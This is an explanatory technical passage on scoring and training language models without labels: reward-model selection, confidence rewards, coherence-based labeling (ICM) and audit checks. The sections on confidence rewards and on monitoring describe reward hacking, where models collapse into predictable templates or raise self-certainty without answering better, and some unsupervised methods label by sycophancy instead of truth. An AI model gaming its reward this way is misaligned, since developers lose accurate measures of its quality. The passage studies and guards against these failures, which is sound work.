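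Their main test used 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Keeping the 30 percent of responses with the highest scores gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 for six reward models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from twelve separate responses. This lowered the selected responses' average rating for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The prompt averages had therefore helped identify better responses, because some prompts had better responses than others.

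They also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without this information were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (.761 against .753), but when used to filter a whole collection across prompts, they selected responses with ratings .118 points lower.

Another test scored each response under its own prompt and then under the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond." The scores still clustered by original prompt, probably because responses to the same prompt share a topic and other features. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between .40 and .58 with the original prompts and only between −.03 and .15 with the generic instruction. Using the same prompt for every response therefore didn't make the scores more comparable as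 measures of quality. A fixed reference prompt, unlike the generic instruction, keeps the question and standardises only the wording around it.

The original correlations are also somewhat inflated, because the people and the models scored the same responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the human and model scores over different responses to each prompt, the correlations were only .22 to .31. Two sets of human ratings compared in the same way had a correlation of .38.

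Cut-offs also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a cut-off set to keep 30 percent of one half of the data kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half but 46 to 60 percent of a related dataset. A preliminary experiment showed no difference between models trained on responses selected with the original scores and models trained on responses selected with the adjusted scores, so better selection may not produce a better model.

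For confidence scores, subtracting the question's average has a similar drawback: it removes the information that a question is hard. A developer who wants the most reliable answers should keep that information and calibrate the score on labelled answers to many questions. But selecting answers by that score will fill the collection with easy questions. If the collection also needs hard ones, the developer can decide how many answers to keep from each topic and use the score only to choose among answers within a topic.

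### Choosing a prompt without labels

A score can also help choose between generating prompts. The simplest method is to run each prompt on the same questions and keep the one with the highest average confidence. This is unreliable if the software scores each answer after the prompt that produced it, since Kim and Kang's results show that a prompt can then score much higher without improving any answer. Scoring all the answers against one reference prompt removes this advantage, although a prompt can still score higher by producing familiar wording or common mistakes.

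Comparing the answers directly avoids averages. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a basic prompt and three questions. One model reads the current prompt and the answers it produced, then writes a new prompt. GPT-4o mini answers the questions using the new prompt, then judges which set of answers is better in four rounds, with the order of the two sets randomised. The prompt that produced the better answers becomes the current prompt, and the process repeats ten times.

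The resulting prompts averaged 66.9 on five benchmarks. Asking the question directly averaged 61.6, the best standard prompting technique averaged 65.0, and the best of five methods that used correct answers averaged 66.6. When a different model wrote the prompts, the average was 66.3, so the small lead over the best method that used correct answers could easily be chance. Producing the prompts cost $0.15 per dataset instead of $4.51. The models date from 2024. On other tasks, a judge comparing answers to only three questions could favour presentation over correctness.

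Another approach uses the worked examples that many prompts already contain. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) measure the probability the model assigns to the examples' outputs, then raise it by adjusting the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. On a format-recognition task, accuracy rose from .07 to .17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from .17 to .36 for Qwen3-4B, but stayed at .07 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy on two other tasks didn't improve for any model.

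This method needs no new labels, but the examples supply correct outputs, so training can't raise the score just by making the model more certain of an arbitrary answer. Saglam and Kalogerias left out entropy because it ignores which output is correct and could make the model settle on wrong tokens. They also limit how far the embeddings can move from the original prompt.

With labels, a developer can optimise accuracy and confidence together. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4.1 using reports on GPT-4.1's mistakes. They chose the final prompt by accuracy and Brier score on a separate labelled set, then tested it on new questions. On HotPotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy rose from 55.5 to 68.4 percent and the Brier score fell from .438 to .241. Even so,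 stating 68.4 percent confidence for every answer would have scored better, at .216.

### Training with confidence as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward often comes from checking the answer against a known solution. Since 2025, several groups have used the model's own confidence instead, which removes the need for known solutions.

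*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives what such rewards do and finds that they strengthen whatever the model already favours. A simple version of the argument uses an answer's log-probability under the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from that model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_0(a \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_0(a \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

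With $\beta = .25$, training raises every probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two answers probabilities of .6 and .4, they become .88 and .12. If the right answer starts at .6 on 60 out of 100 questions and at .4 on the other 40, expected accuracy rises from 52 to 58 percent. If the right answer starts ahead on only 40 questions, accuracy falls from 48 to 42 percent. A weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) pushes accuracy further towards the share of questions on which the right answer starts ahead, which is 60 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

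This agrees with *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, which gives two conditions for a reward based on low entropy to be informative. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions used. Both conditions can hold for school mathematics and fail for questions about popular misconceptions.

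Many of these methods reward certainty about each token rather than the probability of a particular answer. *Self-certainty*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced as a reward in a method called Intuitor, measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability:

$$R = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\big).$$

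Here $T$ is the length of the response, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of .7, .1, .1 and .1 give a reward of .43, and .97, .01, .01 and .01 give 2.08. The reward depends only on how concentrated the distribution is, not on whether the most probable token is correct.

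A model can therefore get a high reward by writing very predictable text. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model with self-certainty as the only reward, and its responses collapsed to templates of about 100 tokens. The entropy of the token distributions fell to between .03 and .17, so almost every next token was predictable. The remedy adds a second reward for agreement among the final answers to a question, and a penalty meant to preserve entropy. Rewarding agreement makes it harder to earn the full reward with an empty template, but a confident mistake that appears in most samples still earns both rewards.

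*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) summarises a systematic study in which the risk of collapse depended on the size of the training set, and models with higher initial entropy did worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes less obvious damage from entropy rewards, which can eventually make a model overconfident and cause it to leave out the words that connect its reasoning steps.

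If the model being trained also computes the reward, its scores can drift even with a fixed reference prompt. Its parameters change with every update, so the same answer with the same prompt can score higher later in training. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer stops this drift, but the model in training can still learn to produce wrong answers that the frozen copy scores too highly.

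Du and colleagues also trained on confidence, but they used known answers to keep confidence tied to correctness. They sampled 30 solutions per question, paired right solutions with wrong ones, and kept the pairs where the right solution led by the most in confidence. They then trained the model to prefer the right solution in each pair. After one round, accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 71.2 to 75.0 percent, and the rate of picking the correct solution out of ten rose from 27.1 to 36.0 percent. After a second round, the picking rate rose to 38.7 percent, but accuracy fell to 71.4 percent. Two comparison methods also lost accuracy in their second round, so repeated self-training may be part of the cause.

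When Du and colleagues trained a Llama model on correct solutions from Qwen, the solutions with the lowest confidence produced a better model than those with the highest, whichever of three models measured the confidence. The model may learn the least from the easiest solutions. But without labels to remove the wrong solutions first, choosing low-confidence solutions would mostly select mistakes.

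### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, scores a whole set of labels instead of one answer at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label claims as true or false without any human labels. For each claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the model sees all the other labelled claims in the prompt, and the software records the probability it gives to $y_i$. The total score is

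$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the most probable label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. Unlike a score against a fixed reference prompt, each label's score depends on the other labels in the prompt, which change during the search.

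The table shows accuracy after training Llama models on labels from different sources. The benchmark labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each comes from one human annotator.

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

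These results are much stronger than the simple sharpening argument might suggest. Wen and colleagues also note that they tested more broadly than related studies of entropy rewards, which focused on mathematics and programming with particular Qwen models. The benchmarks are public, so some of them could have been in Llama's pre-training data, but ICM also worked on private data. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with an ICM reward model matched one trained with human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and programming. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the two assistants.

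ICM can only find a concept that the model already has and considers relevant to the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems, counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair, and asked the model only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't already associate good poems with the sun and the search had no other source for that preference.

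The search can also settle on the useless solution of giving every claim the same label, since each label is then easy to predict from the rest. Without the check for contradictions, which forbids ranking both A above B and B above A, this almost always happened on Alpaca, though it rarely happened on TruthfulQA. The check can't rule out every bad solution, because reversing all the preferences wouldn't create any contradictions. Only the model's prior sense of the concept favours the correct preferences over the reversed ones.

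A model can also find some other feature of the text more easily than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several label-free methods on versions of GSM8K with an added feature. A feature related to sycophancy lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense. The study's explanation is that sycophancy is more salient to the model, so the methods are more likely to label by it instead of by correctness.

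*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the log-probability of a whole set of answers, computed by adding each answer to the prompt before scoring the next. ICM is a close variant that conditions each label on all the others. In the paper's example, a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability .3. Otherwise they use one of two other sauces on burgers and one of two others on fries, and each of these four pairs has probability .175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though each of the other sauces is more likely for its food separately (.35 against .30).

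Their main theorem covers training with some labelled examples plus a preference for coherent answers. It shows that the best source of that preference is the model whose distribution is closest to the one that produced the true answers, which in practice suggests a pre-trained language model. "Best" means that this choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases, so another method could do better on typical ones. The researchers only conjecture that coherence works without any labelled examples, and they support this with an informal argument.

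In their experiment, accuracy rose and later declined. A Llama model with one billion parameters answered the same 100 mathematics questions in 40 rounds, each time with some of its earlier answers in the prompt. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy in each run's best round, about halfway through, averaged 45.9 percent, but finding that round requires labels, and taking the maximum of 40 noisy results overstates what a developer could expect. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model with a different prompt, so much of the gain may come from ability the model already had but didn't show in the starting set-up.

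In early versions of the experiment, the model's answers sometimes narrowed to a small set. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by taking half of each new answer's probability from the original prompt, which kept early mistakes from compounding. They also suggest stopping early and using fewer unlabelled questions.

### Checks during selection and training

The most useful check is to label some of the selected answers at regular intervals. A random sample of all the model's answers isn't enough, because the errors that matter are the ones that score high. For selection, the developer can compare the accuracy of the winners from pools of 1, 4, 16 and 50 candidates and stop enlarging the pool when accuracy levels off. For training, the developer can reuse the same few hundred questions after every round. With 300 labels and accuracy near 75 percent, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a drop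 of 8 points is a reason to stop but a drop of 1 point isn't. The fall from 75.0 to 71.4 percent in the second round of confidence training is only about 1.4 standard errors at this sample size, so the audit could easily have missed it. With 1,000 labels, it would be about 2.6 standard errors. Tracking the model's success at judging solutions would not have revealed the fall, because that was still improving.

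A developer can also leave one score out of the training objective and use it as a check. For instance, if training rewards self-certainty, the developer can track P(True) from a frozen copy of the model, using the fixed reference prompt. A rise in self-certainty without a rise in P(True) suggests that the model is learning to raise its reward rather than to answer better. This check is weaker than an audit because both scores can be high for the same learned mistake. It also stops being useful if the developer keeps adjusting the training until P(True) looks good, because P(True) has then become part of the objective.

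The developer should write down the stopping rule before training starts. One reasonable rule is to stop when audited accuracy is more than two standard errors below its best value on two checks in a row, then return to the best saved version. Some warning signs can be detected without labeled data and justify an immediate audit, such as responses suddenly getting shorter, entropy close to zero, or almost every claim getting the same label. The developer should test the version they keep on new questions, just as they would the best layer for a probe.
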